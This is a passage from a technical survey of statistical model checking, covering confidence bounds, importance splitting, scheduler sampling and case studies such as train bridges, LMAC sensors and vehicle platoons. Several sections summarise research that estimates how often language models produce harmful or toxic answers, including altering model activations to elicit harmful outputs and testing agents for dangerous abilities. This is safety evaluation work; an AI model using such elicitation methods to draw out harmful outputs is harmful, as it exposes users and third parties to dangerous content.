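| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper-Pearson: sound | stops when a Clopper-Pearson interval is narrow: unsound |

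Only two of the ten tools that let the user set a margin handled that case soundly, and both used Okamoto's inefficient formula. Budde and colleagues changed their own tool, MODES, to calculate the number of runs in advance from the Clopper-Pearson interval. Users of UPPAAL SMC can avoid the problem by setting the number of runs themselves.

Averages are harder to estimate than probabilities. A rare but very expensive run, for example, can dominate the average cost without appearing in the sample. Budde and colleagues tested common methods for estimating averages on 44 standard model instances, with a nominal confidence of 95%. One method stops sampling once a confidence interval based on the normal distribution is narrow enough. On the worst instance, its intervals contained the true average only 72% of the time. Sound methods exist, but they require known lower and upper bounds on the result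 of a single run.

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) used MultiVeStA to estimate the average share of "happy" agents in a simulation with one language-model agent, with a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1. The tool stopped after 20 simulations because the results varied little. Using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, would require 738 simulations for the same interval width. The 20 simulations took about two and a half hours, so 738 would have taken almost four days.

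### When no run fails

For serious failures, the engineer hopes to see none at all. If each run fails with probability p, the probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This falls below 5% once p exceeds

1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

which is therefore the exact 95% upper bound on p after n clean runs. It is close to 3/n. A hundred clean runs give a bound of 3.0%, and 738 give 0.41%. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean runs.

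This bound puts the whole 5% error on one side. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side and is somewhat wider. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in three runs out of three, whose success rate could, at 95% confidence, be as low as 0.29.

A single failure among the 29,956 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. An engineer who had planned to allow one failure could have reached 1 in 10,000 with about 47,400 runs. But if the engineer sees the failure and then adds runs until the bound falls back to 1 in 10,000, the 95% confidence level no longer holds, because the results are again determining when to stop.

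Estimating a rare probability takes many more runs than finding an upper bound for it. For example, estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence takes about 3.8 million runs.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting reduces this cost by taking the runs that come closest to failing and continuing each of them several times. Suppose the lease model has different editing times. Every edit takes at least 10 seconds, and of the edits still unfinished at any later moment, nine out of ten finish within the next five seconds. An edit then lasts beyond 30 seconds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The engineer sets levels at 15, 20, 25 and 30 seconds and does the following:

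1. Start 1,000 runs, and stop each one when A saves or when 15 seconds have passed. Suppose A is still editing at 15 seconds in 104 of them.
2. Save the states of those 104 runs and start 1,000 new runs from them. Suppose 97 reach 20 seconds.
3. Start 1,000 runs from those 97 states. Suppose 101 reach 25 seconds.
4. Start 1,000 runs from those 101 states. Suppose 95 reach 30 seconds.

The estimate is 0.104 × 0.097 × 0.101 × 0.095, or 0.97 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 19%. It took 4,000 short runs. With 4,000 ordinary runs, there would have been a 67% chance of seeing no late write, and the same precision would have required about 278,000. Each stage here starts with the same number of runs. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) traces this advice to a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues of how the number of copies affects precision and the amount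 of computation.

Splitting helps only if the copies of a run can turn out differently. If the model stores A's full editing time in a variable and the simulator copies that variable with the rest of the state, every copy will finish editing at the same moment. The simulator therefore has to redraw the remaining editing time for each copy.

Splitting can also miss a route to failure. Suppose one edit in 5,000 runs into a server outage at the start and takes a full minute. The probability of a late write is now about 3 in 10,000. But there is an 82% chance that the first 1,000 runs include no outage, and in that case splitting will only multiply ordinary slow edits and return about 1 in 10,000. If the runs include one outage, its copies survive every level and the estimate is about 11 in 10,000. The average over many repetitions is correct, but most single results are too low, with no sign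 that they are. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes a similar problem in a related method. When there are several routes to failure, the samples can get stuck in one region, which makes the estimate inaccurate.

The error of a splitting estimate is also harder to quantify than that of an ordinary estimate. Runs with a common ancestor are not independent, and the estimate is a product of several fractions, so the Clopper-Pearson interval does not apply. Budde and colleagues leave sound intervals for rare-event methods to future work.

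### Splitting the runs of language-model agents

To apply splitting to real agents, an engineer would have to save a run partway through and restart it from that point. For two workers with a lease, the saved state would include the files, the messages in transit, the time left on the lease and everything in each model's context. This is feasible inside a closed test environment, but not once an agent has sent an email or changed a record on someone else's server.

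Each continuation also needs fresh randomness. Language models normally pick each word at random from a distribution, so the engineer can give each continuation a new random seed. With sampling turned off, all the copies would do much the same thing. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, shows that restarting is practical on a small scale. Its experiment branched runs of the model Qwen3-8B from 12 saved checkpoints, with 32 independent seeds for each recovery action, giving 1,152 branches in total.

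Measuring how close an unfinished run is to failure is harder. In the lease model, the time A has spent editing is a perfect measure. For a language model, editing time is weak evidence of whether it has lost track of the lease or will read the file again before saving. *Divergent Paths* (2026) suggests one possible measure, an estimate of the unfinished run's chance of success based on its history so far and a few finished runs of the same task.

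In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied a form of splitting to single responses and found that the quality of this measure has a large effect. Their method keeps a fixed number of partly written responses and pauses at intervals to group them by apparent closeness to the rare event. It then copies responses in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones. Each response carries a weight, and copying or dropping responses leaves their group's total weight unchanged. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is therefore correct on average, even if the grouping is useless.

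Grouping partial runs by something that doesn't predict failure can make the estimate worse than ordinary sampling. In one experiment, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation of a harmless opening about once in 80,000 attempts. When Liu and colleagues grouped the partial stories at random, their method was 0.18 times as efficient as ordinary sampling and estimated the probability as zero in about nine repetitions out of ten. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far gave an efficiency of only 0.38, because the first few words of a story reveal little about how it will end. The best version used the model's internal activations at first and the toxicity score later. It was 2.16 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, a modest gain compared with the factor of about 70 in the lease example. Grouping would be harder still for several agents working on shared files, because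 how close a run is to failure depends on all of them together.

Importance sampling, a different method with a similar name, makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Altering activations requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. *SCARCE* (2026) adds that someone has to design a suitable way of making failures more common for each domain.

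### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach is to measure how close ordinary runs come to failing and extend the trend. With the editing times from the splitting example, 1,000 runs would include about 100 edits longer than 15 seconds, ten longer than 20 and one longer than 25. These counts lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and extending the line to 30 seconds gives an estimated late-write probability of 1 in 10,000, even though no run had a late write.

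Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for prompts. For each test prompt, they measured the probability q that the model responds with some unwanted behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted q to a score, −log(−log q), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions. They then extended the line to forecast the highest q among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest q among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

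These forecasts have no confidence level. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work and assume the test and later prompts come from the same distribution. An estimate within a factor of ten is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it is much weaker than a sound interval.

The method did less well in a later test by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026). *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* used real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons why this can happen. The line may bend upwards beyond the observed scores, or the later prompts may include a dangerous kind that is too rare to appear in the test set. The server outage is an example of the second. Most samples of 1,000 edits would contain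 no outage, so the line would still predict 1 in 10,000, although the true value would be three times as high.

Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that no forecaster can fix this if common inputs carry little information about rare ones. They instead train the model itself so that its worst cases follow the line that the forecast extends. In two artificial settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a grid with rare traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. An engineer could use this method only on agents they can retrain.

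### What the guarantee covers

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate p, the probability that a simulated run of a model breaks a property within a time limit. If the engineer fixes the model, the property, the time limit and the number of runs before the simulation starts, and uses a sound method at 95% confidence, the interval that the simulation will produce has at least a 95% chance of containing p. Up to one in twenty such intervals may miss p, and the engineer can't tell which.

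An engineer who checks 20 properties at 95% confidence each should expect one wrong interval in the worst case. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the engineer can divide δ by 20, which raises Okamoto's number of runs for a margin of 0.05 from 738 to 1,337. In small samples, this correction can change the result. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, separate intervals gave a definite result at one of the 12 checkpoints, but intervals that held for all 12 together gave none.

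The probability p applies only to the distribution the runs were drawn from. In the lease model, editing times are distributed uniformly between 5 and 35 seconds. If the engineer samples real agents, p applies to the particular tasks, prompts and model versions used. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses to artificially generated prompts. They found that the probabilities varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and they warn against treating these estimates as rates in actual use.

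The guarantee also covers only a single run, while users care about what happens over weeks. If the probability of a late write is 1 in 10,000 per lease and the coordinator grants 1,000 leases a day, a late write will happen about once every ten days. This conversion is simple because each lease starts afresh, and it becomes harder when an agent can build on earlier attempts.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out such a case for tests of dangerous abilities, where completing the task is the bad outcome. The task has four steps. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support this for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps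 the steps it has already passed, the limit is only 10, because the four successes no longer have to come in a row and can fall in many more combinations of attempts.

Both figures hold only if the agent is no more likely to pass a step in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and their test does not check it. The assumption could fail if an agent that reaches step three by itself has notes or files that the prepared version lacked.

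## What has the method shown about protocols written by hand?

Handwritten protocols are the easiest place to see what sampling adds to exhaustive search, because their rules can go into a model unchanged. Researchers have tried sampling on protocols for trains sharing a bridge, radio sensors sharing a frequency, devices electing a leader, and cars driving in a convoy.

### Trains at a bridge

UPPAAL comes with a model of several trains that need to cross a one-track bridge. Each train signals when it approaches. If the bridge is occupied, a controller stops the train and puts it in a queue, then restarts it when the bridge is free. Trains can't stop instantly, so the controller has to act before a deadline. The system works like a lock, with the bridge as the shared resource and the controller as the coordinator.

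An exhaustive search can prove the most important property, that two trains never cross at once. In a speed test with 20 trains, Bulychev and colleagues used sampling to check only that the property holds with probability at least 0.9999.

Sampling is more useful for estimating how long a train is likely to wait, which depends on how often the other trains arrive. David and colleagues gave the trains exponentially distributed arrival times, with train 5 arriving at six times the rate of train 0. Crossing the bridge takes 3 to 5 time units. They estimated the probability that a train crosses within 100 time units. At 95% confidence, the probability was between 0.541 and 0.641 for train 0 and between 0.944 and 1 for train 5. Further tests against thresholds narrowed the intervals to 0.541–0.59 and 0.97–1, though the overall confidence may be somewhat below 95%.

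The simulations also revealed patterns that are hard to see in the model. The likely crossing times of train 0 form several peaks, with dips where other trains tend to occupy the bridge. In another experiment, Bulychev and colleagues plotted the queue during a single run and noticed that it rarely seemed to fall below three trains after the start. They turned this into a query and found that the probability that the queue would fall below three trains at any point between times 20 and 300 was between 0.102 and 0.123.

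### Sensors that share time slots

LMAC is a protocol for networks of small radio sensors. It divides time into frames and each frame into slots, and each sensor needs a slot in which its messages don't collide with another sensor's. No central coordinator assigns the slots, so a new sensor waits a random number of frames, listens for one full frame to detect which slots are taken, and picks one that seems free. Two sensors may still pick the same slot, and neither can detect the collision, because a sensor can't listen while it is sending. A neighbour has to detect the collision and report it so that the sensors can choose again.

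In *Modelling and Verification of the LMAC Protocol for Wireless Sensor Networks*, Fehnker, van Hoesel and Mader exhaustively checked every connected network of four or five sensors, using more than 8,000 model-checking runs. They found networks in which collisions can continue forever, a form of livelock. State explosion kept them from checking larger networks, and they couldn't determine with their method whether endless collisions were likely or merely possible.

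David and colleagues assigned probabilities to the random wait in two of the problematic networks, a chain of four sensors and a ring of four. UPPAAL's *SMC Case Studies*, a web page of worked examples, lists the two settings they compared. In one, all four possible waits were equally likely. In the other, the waits had weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, so each sensor chose the shortest wait half the time.

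In the chain, 89.21% of runs had no collisions when the waits were equally likely, and 87.06% had none with the unequal weights. No run had more than seven collisions, however long it lasted, so the chain always recovered. In the ring, most runs also had at most seven collisions, but the other 0.35% had a very large number. In those runs the collisions kept adding up, which suggests that the network never recovered.

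The choice between equal and unequal weights matters less. UPPAAL's developers see some evidence in favour of equal weights, but the difference in the chain is only about two percentage points. In the ring, the published figures are better with unequal weights, with 88.39% of runs free of collisions compared with 87.06% for equal weights.

A share of 0.35% is also hard to measure, since the 738 runs that give a margin of 0.05 would contain only two or three such cases. In a later study, Bulychev and colleagues generated about 19 million runs in half an hour on 128 processor cores, enough for a margin of 0.05 percentage points. To look for endless collisions, they also simulated each network for 1,000 time units and then for 2,000. The number of collisions stops growing if a network recovers, but in the longer runs the groups with many collisions had almost the same probability as before and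 exactly twice as many collisions. This is good evidence, though not proof, that those collisions never stop. Chains and rings avoided collisions entirely in over 90% of runs, while a star, in which all the other sensors surround a central one, did so in only 8%.

Sampling was also fast enough to search for bad layouts among networks of ten sensors. UPPAAL's developers generated 10,000 random networks and estimated, for each, the probability of more than 42 collisions within 2,000 time units. The highest was 0.63. They then used a heuristic to construct 5,120 different networks, and the highest probability rose to 0.92. Testing only random networks would have badly underestimated the worst case, and the heuristic may also have missed worse networks.

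Exact probabilities are available only for simpler versions of the protocol. Vighio computed some, but first had to simplify the model so that a probabilistic model checker could handle its states.

### Electing a leader

FireWire is a type of cable connection for video and audio equipment. Whenever someone adds or removes a device, the devices have to elect a leader to manage the connection. According to PRISM's documentation, they all start with equal status and know only their direct neighbours.

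UPPAAL's version of this protocol has two devices that start in contention and break the tie by each randomly entering a fast or a slow mode. An exhaustive search of the model shows that device 1 can't become leader in less than 164 time units, a limit that sampling could not establish. But an engineer deciding how long to wait before declaring an election a failure needs to know how long elections usually take. In the simulations, when device 1 won, it mostly did so at around 200 time units.

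The developers also tested a case where device 1 enters the fast mode 80% of the time and device 2 only 20%. They compared the probabilities that each device has settled into a role, whether as leader or not. Device 1's probability was higher from about 200 time units, but both were close to 100% by about 600. The bias therefore mainly affected how soon each device settled. Bulychev and colleagues needed just over ten minutes on one processor core to estimate a few FireWire probabilities to within 0.005 at 99.9% confidence.

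Other groups have to agree on something without choosing a leader. Dubois, Larsen and Srba, in *Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Timed-Arc Petri Nets*, studied fireflies synchronising their flashes, using a related model in which every moving token has its own clock. Each firefly needs time to charge, then flashes after a random delay or as soon as it sees another flash. In 18,456 runs, four fireflies synchronised within 30 seconds with an estimated probability of 0.997, give or take 0.01. With ten fireflies, the probability fell to 0.917 within 30 seconds, but was 0.998 within 60 seconds. A time limit based on tests of a small group can therefore be too short for a larger one.

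### Cars in a convoy

In a platoon, cars drive close behind one another and coordinate their speed by radio. Researchers at the University of Pisa and their colleagues have modelled four-car platoons in UPPAAL, using clocks to represent positions and speeds as well as time. The clock for a car's position changes at a rate equal to the car's speed, and the clock for its speed changes at a rate equal to its acceleration.

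Bernardeschi, Lettieri and Rossi, in *Statistical Model Checking of Cooperative Autonomous Driving Systems*, modelled communication delay as a lag, so each car approaches its target acceleration gradually. After 368 runs per property, they concluded at 95% confidence that each follower stays behind the car in front with probability at least 0.99. When they made the cars react more weakly to errors in speed and distance, a simulated run ended in a crash. Their model treats cars as points, so two cars that partly overlapped would still have counted as safe.

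Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon*, corrected this by requiring more than four metres, the length of a car, between the positions of neighbouring cars. They also added engine torque and tyres that slip on different road surfaces. In their model, follower i aims for the following acceleration and speed:

a<sub>ref</sub> = a<sub>i−1</sub> + k<sub>1</sub>(v<sub>i−1</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>)

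v<sub>ref</sub> = v<sub>i−1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>i−1</sub> − x<sub>i</sub> − d)

Here x, v and a are position, speed and acceleration, i − 1 is the car in front, and d is the desired distance. The constants k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> determine how strongly the car reacts to differences. For example, a car that is too far back aims to drive faster than the one ahead.

This version assumes that messages arrive instantly. The disturbances come from the road and other cars. The leader accelerates for 30 to 40 seconds, holds its speed for 20 to 30, and brakes for 10 to 20, with all durations within each range equally likely. After a minute, the first follower leaves the platoon and sends a signal so that the car behind it follows the leader instead.

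On dry asphalt, all 138 simulated five-minute drives were free of collisions. At 97% confidence, the probability that a drive is safe is therefore at least 0.97. This is a weak guarantee for traffic, since it doesn't rule out a collision in one drive out of 34. On snow, the lower limit on this probability was 0.96 with engine torque capped at 300 newton-metres and 0.94 with a cap of 900. The confidence intervals overlap, so these results don't establish that stronger acceleration causes more collisions, although this is physically plausible.

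On ice, with a desired distance of 15 metres and a cap of 300 newton-metres, cars collided in almost two thirds of the runs, mostly because the last car ran into the one ahead. An exhaustive search that ignored probabilities would have shown only that a collision is possible. Bernardeschi and colleagues report 459 safe runs out of 1,271, which is 36.1%, but give an interval of 30% to 36%. That interval doesn't match the counts, for which the Clopper-Pearson interval at 97% confidence is about 33% to 39%, so one of the published numbers is probably a misprint.

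The platoon avoided collisions on ice when the desired distance was 10 metres and torque was capped at 100 newton-metres, but with so little torque the cars couldn't hold their positions. Even on dry asphalt, with a desired distance of 20 metres, none of the 138 runs kept the average distances within 10% of the target. A platoon can avoid collisions by drifting apart, and a group of agents can avoid conflicts by never doing any work, so the engineer has to check for progress as well as safety.

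*Statistical Model Checking for the Analysis of Attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, by Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues from the same group, describes another model, in which cars send their data over a network to a central controller. Each message takes an exponentially distributed time, 33 milliseconds on average.

The leader follows one of three equally likely driving patterns, and after 30 seconds one car starts sending false data about its own movement. In simulated runs, that car either hit the leader or fell behind, depending on the direction of the error. Very small errors had no noticeable effect on the distances during the first ten seconds.

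### What made these cases work

In all these models, the engineers knew the rules every component follows. A sensor that receives a report of a collision chooses a new slot because the protocol requires it, and a platoon car calculates its acceleration from a formula the engineers can copy into the model. Engineers have no such formula for robot missions planned with learned policies, for example.

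Some of the randomness was also part of the design. LMAC sensors and FireWire devices wait for random times so that they don't keep acting in step, and a designer can set those probabilities instead of estimating them. Other numbers came from engineering data. For instance, the energy figures in the LMAC model match those of an actual implementation, which used 0.21 millijoules to transmit, 0.22 to receive and 0.02 to listen. With these figures, Bulychev and colleagues found that a ring of sensors uses about 10% more energy than a chain.

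The researchers still had to assume several distributions. David and colleagues chose the arrival rates of the trains, and those rates are why train 5 usually crosses sooner. They also chose the weights for the LMAC waits. In the platoon, the leader's driving pattern is invented. Bernardeschi and colleagues consider it an advantage that UPPAAL adds variability they don't have to model explicitly, but the tool's default distributions are not measurements of how people drive. The exponential network delay also understates how bad connections can get. With an average of 33 milliseconds, fewer than one message in a million takes longer than half a second, so the model contains practically no lost connections.

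None of these studies compared its probabilities with measurements from a physical system. Bernardeschi and colleagues came closest in the platoon study, comparing their model with an earlier simulation in Simulink, another modelling tool. The average distances between cars differed by at most half a metre when the target was 15 metres. This agreement makes a programming error less likely, but both simulations could share a wrong assumption about real cars.

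Finally, the runs took little computing time. The 19 million LMAC runs took about 12 milliseconds of processor time each. Increasing the size of a model from 5 trains to 40 raised the time for one estimate from 3.5 seconds to 75. By contrast, each MultiVeStA simulation with a single language-model agent took about seven and a half minutes. At that speed, 19 million runs done one after another would take about 270 years.

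## What happens to choices that the model leaves open?

So far, the lease model has made the coordinator give the file to B after 30 seconds. Suppose the engineer hasn't settled this yet, and the model lets the coordinator either reassign the expired lease to B or renew it for A by ten seconds. The probability of a late write is 1/6, as before, if the coordinator always reassigns, and zero if it always renews, because every edit ends by 35 seconds and the renewed lease lasts until 40.

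Computer scientists use the term nondeterminism for choices to which a model assigns no probabilities. An exhaustive search can follow every option, but a simulated run can follow only one, so the simulator needs a rule, called a scheduler or strategy, for making these choices. Until someone supplies one, the model has no single failure probability. The simplest models with such choices are Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains where some states offer several options.

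### Tossing a coin

*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) reports that many sampling tools pick every option with equal probability without asking the user. In the lease example, such a tool chooses between the two options with equal probability when the lease expires, so its estimate approaches 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. That estimate is correct for a coordinator that chooses this way, but the engineer never specified that this one does.

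Hartmanns considers this practice dangerous because the result can fall anywhere between the lowest and highest possible values. In one of his examples, a process takes between 2 and 100 time steps, depending on how two open choices turn out. Uniform choices gave about 27 steps, and a very small change to the model raised this to 35. Acting as early as possible gave 3 steps and acting as late as possible gave 2, so trying only these two extremes would have missed the worst case of 100. His own simulator, modes, therefore stops with an error by default when it reaches an open choice. UPPAAL SMC applies its standard rules instead. In the earlier example with two exits, it takes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, but a scheduler could take either exit with certainty.

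Some open choices don't affect the result. Suppose two computers each send a message in the same time slot with probability one half. The model may leave open which one acts first, but the messages collide in a quarter of runs either way. Hartmanns developed checks that run during the simulation and stop it unless the choice is shown to make no difference. The checks cannot confirm every such choice, and he expects difficulties with timed automata, where the passage of time links all components.

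### The range over all schedulers

Let P<sub>σ</sub> be the probability of failure under a scheduler σ. For a given class of schedulers, the lowest and highest values are

P<sub>min</sub> = inf<sub>σ</sub> P<sub>σ</sub> and P<sub>max</sub> = sup<sub>σ</sub> P<sub>σ</sub>

In the lease example, the minimum and maximum probabilities of a late write are 0 and 1/6. A coordinator that reassigns with probability q has a late-write probability of q/6, which lies between them.

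This range is useful when the agent is learned. Suppose the coordinator is a language model. Nobody can write down its policy, but at each expired lease it will either renew or reassign. Its policy settles every open choice, so the policy is one of the schedulers, and its failure probability lies between the minimum and the maximum. The argument requires no test runs, and the range stays valid if someone retrains the model or changes its prompt.

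However, the model must contain every move the agent can make. If the real coordinator can also take the file away after 20 seconds, the late-write probability can reach 1/2, well outside the range.

The class of schedulers must also allow at least as much information and memory as the agent has. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (D'Argenio, Gerhold and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this matters with a model in which a scheduler has to guess which of two random timers will run out first. A realistic scheduler succeeds half the time. But if the simulator draws both times in advance and the scheduler can read them, which the paper calls a prophetic scheduler, it can be chosen to succeed always or never.

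The same thing could happen with leases. Suppose the coordinator chooses which of two workers gets the file, and each worker's editing time is uniform between 5 and 35 seconds. If the coordinator can't see the future, the probability of a late write is 1/6 whichever worker it chooses. A scheduler that can read the stored editing times could reduce this to 1/36 by picking the faster worker, or raise it to 11/36 by picking the slower one. The range from 1/36 to 11/36 is still valid for real coordinators, but it is wider than necessary.

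Too little memory is worse, because the range may exclude the real agent. In another model from the 2017 paper, the scheduler has to choose according to which of two timers ran out first, but both clocks show the same value when it chooses. With memory it can always choose correctly, and without memory it is right only half the time. A language model usually has earlier messages in its context, so a range computed for schedulers without memory may not cover it.

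Even a correct range is often too wide to help. Over ten independent leases, the probability of at least one late write ranges from 0 to 84%, depending on the coordinator. If worker A is a language model that may save at any moment between 5 and 35 seconds, and the coordinator always reassigns, the range for a single lease is 0 to 100%. The probability is 0 if A always saves after ten seconds, and 100% if it always waits until the lease has expired. If the maximum is acceptable, the engineer doesn't need to know anything else about the agent. Otherwise, the engineer learns little from the range about the agent actually in use.

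### Sampling schedulers

When a model is too large for an exhaustive search, an engineer can sample schedulers as well as runs. Storing a scheduler as a table, with an entry for every state, could take as much memory as the exhaustive search. Lightweight scheduler sampling represents each scheduler by a single number:

1. Draw a random 32-bit number to identify the scheduler.
2. Simulate a run. At each choice between k options, combine this number with the current state and apply a hash function, which scrambles them into a new number.
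3. Divide the new number by k, and let the remainder determine which option to take.
4. Simulate many runs in this way to estimate the failure probability, then start again with another scheduler.

An identifier always selects the same option in a given state, so all runs with that identifier follow the same scheduler. The engineer can restrict the information a scheduler uses by leaving part of the state out of the hash, or give it memory by including the history.

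Limiting the information a scheduler can use matters when several agents act separately. *Sampling Distributed Schedulers for Resilient Space Communication* (2020) looks for ways to route messages through a satellite network. Standard model checking would produce strategies that depend on the state of the whole network, which a satellite can't observe, so the paper gives each satellite its own scheduler that uses only local data.

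Sampling can find a bad scheduler but can't show that there is no worse one. If the worst of 10,000 sampled schedulers has a failure probability between 12% and 22%, the true maximum is at least 12%, and it could be anything up to 100%. D'Argenio and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of such sampling. (By Okamoto's formula, 95% confidence in all 10,000 intervals at once takes 2,580 runs per scheduler.)

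The rarer nearly optimal schedulers are, the more sampling it takes to find one, as *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains. Suppose a failure requires one particular choice out of two in each of 20 states. Only about one scheduler in a million makes all 20 choices, so a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Giving schedulers more information can make the search harder, because they then have more decisions to get right. In one of the 2017 experiments, the best possible scheduler reached its goal with certainty, but the best one D'Argenio and colleagues found by sampling 10,000 at a time reached it with a probability of only about 0.79.

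The 2025 paper extends the method to trade-offs between several goals. On a benchmark with an estimated 2.7 billion states, sampling took 3 to 11 seconds, while an exhaustive tool did not finish within an hour. But nobody knows how close the sampling results were to the best possible. On another benchmark, with 36,000 states, the exhaustive tool took 21 seconds, and the trade-offs found by sampling were off by a factor of 10 to 32.

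A more directed way to search is to train a neural network to act as the scheduler. In *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*, Hartmanns and Klauck (2022) compare scheduler sampling with this deep learning approach and with exhaustive checking.

### Searching all schedulers in a simpler model

An exhaustive tool can find the true maximum by working backwards from failure. In the lease model, if A is still editing when the lease expires, reassigning leads to a late write with probability 1 and renewing with probability 0. The tool keeps the higher value and multiplies it by 1/6, the probability of reaching that point. In a Markov decision process, if schedulers can see the complete state, memory does not change the maximum or minimum probability of reaching a failure, so the tool needs to consider only schedulers that always make the same choice in a given state.

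Clocks make this harder. Probabilistic timed automata have clocks, open delays and random choices between listed outcomes, but no continuous distributions of delays. One way to check them is to divide the clock values into finitely many regions, as Alur and Dill did. Hartmanns considers this approach impractical. For three clocks and a largest constant of 35, his upper bound on the number of regions is about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> per location. Another approach, called digital clocks, restricts clocks to whole-number values, which gives the lease model at most 43,808 combinations of clock values per location. Digital clocks work only if every clock limit includes its end point (x ≤ 35 but not x < 35) and no condition compares two clocks.

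To use this method, the engineer has to replace A's uniform editing time. The new model could, for example, specify that A finishes between 5 and 29 seconds with probability 0.8 and between 29 and 35 with probability 0.2, leaving the exact moment open. The maximum probability of a late write is then 0.2, which is a valid upper limit for the original model. It is slightly above the true maximum of 1/6 because the scheduler can now delay every edit in the second group until after the lease expires. If the split were at exactly 30 seconds, the scheduler could make every edit in the first group end at the same instant as the lease, just after the coordinator reassigns the file, and the maximum would rise to 1.

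### Four readings of one UPPAAL model

UPPAAL can treat open choices in several ways. Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *UPPAAi*, which connects the tool to language models, describe four readings of the same kind of model. Applied to the lease, they are:

| Reading | What settles the open choices | Question about the lease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | nothing; the tool explores every option | Can a late write happen? | yes or no, often with an example run |
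| Stochastic timed automata | probabilities, by default or from the engineer | How likely is a late write within 60 seconds? | an estimate with a confidence interval |
| Timed game | the coordinator makes some choices and an opponent makes the others | Can the coordinator prevent late writes whatever the workers do? | yes or no, with a winning strategy if there is one |
| Timed Markov decision process | the coordinator makes some choices and the others are random | How should the coordinator act to keep B's average wait short? | a learned strategy that is close to the best |

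The coordinator wins the game by always renewing, no matter when A chooses to save, as long as A finishes within 35 seconds. The result doesn't depend on how likely each editing time is. But it applies only to a coordinator that follows this strategy, so it guarantees nothing about a language model that may decide differently.

Always renewing also makes B wait. UPPAAL Stratego, the part of the tool that learns strategies, can first compute which choices are safe and then learn which of those keep the wait short. If the coordinator can see when A saves, it could pass the file on then.

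A case study in the UPPAAi paper shows how much the reading of open choices can matter. Claude, Anthropic's language model, built a UPPAAL model of a storm-water pond, in which a controller adjusts the outlet every 30 minutes. The aim was to keep the pond as full as possible without overflowing. The water level averaged 0.22 metres when the controller chose at random and 1.32 metres when it followed a learned strategy. The pond overflowed in roughly 5% of runs or fewer in both cases, so the random controller looked just as safe, but only because the pond was nearly empty.

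Exhaustive search can also find failures that random delays almost never produce. In Fischer's protocol, which lets processes take turns using a resource, Claude changed one "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". Two processes could then use the resource at once, but only if two events happened at exactly the same instant. The search found such a run in 0.007 seconds.

Dolog and colleagues also report a case where the readings corrected a mistake. Claude had predicted that a network schedule would miss its deadline with probability 1/64, or about 1.6%. Sampling gave a higher range, 2.7% to 3.8%. An exhaustive check then found a second failing combination of clock offsets, so the correct probability was 2/64, or about 3.1%.

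### What a group of agents can achieve

Strategic logics extend the idea of a game to groups of agents. They express statements such as "these two agents can finish within a minute with probability at least 0.9, whatever the others do". *Probabilistic Timed ATL* (Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) defines such a logic for agents with continuous clocks. Each agent in the group sees only its own local state and has no memory of earlier states, while the other agents may use any strategy.

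In one example, a voter wants to vote for a chosen candidate within eight time units with probability at least 0.8. The probability that someone coerces the voter depends on the voting method. Voting by post succeeds with probability 0.9, voting online with 0.6, and voting at a polling station with 0.99. But the polling station opens only at time 10, so the voter has to vote by post.

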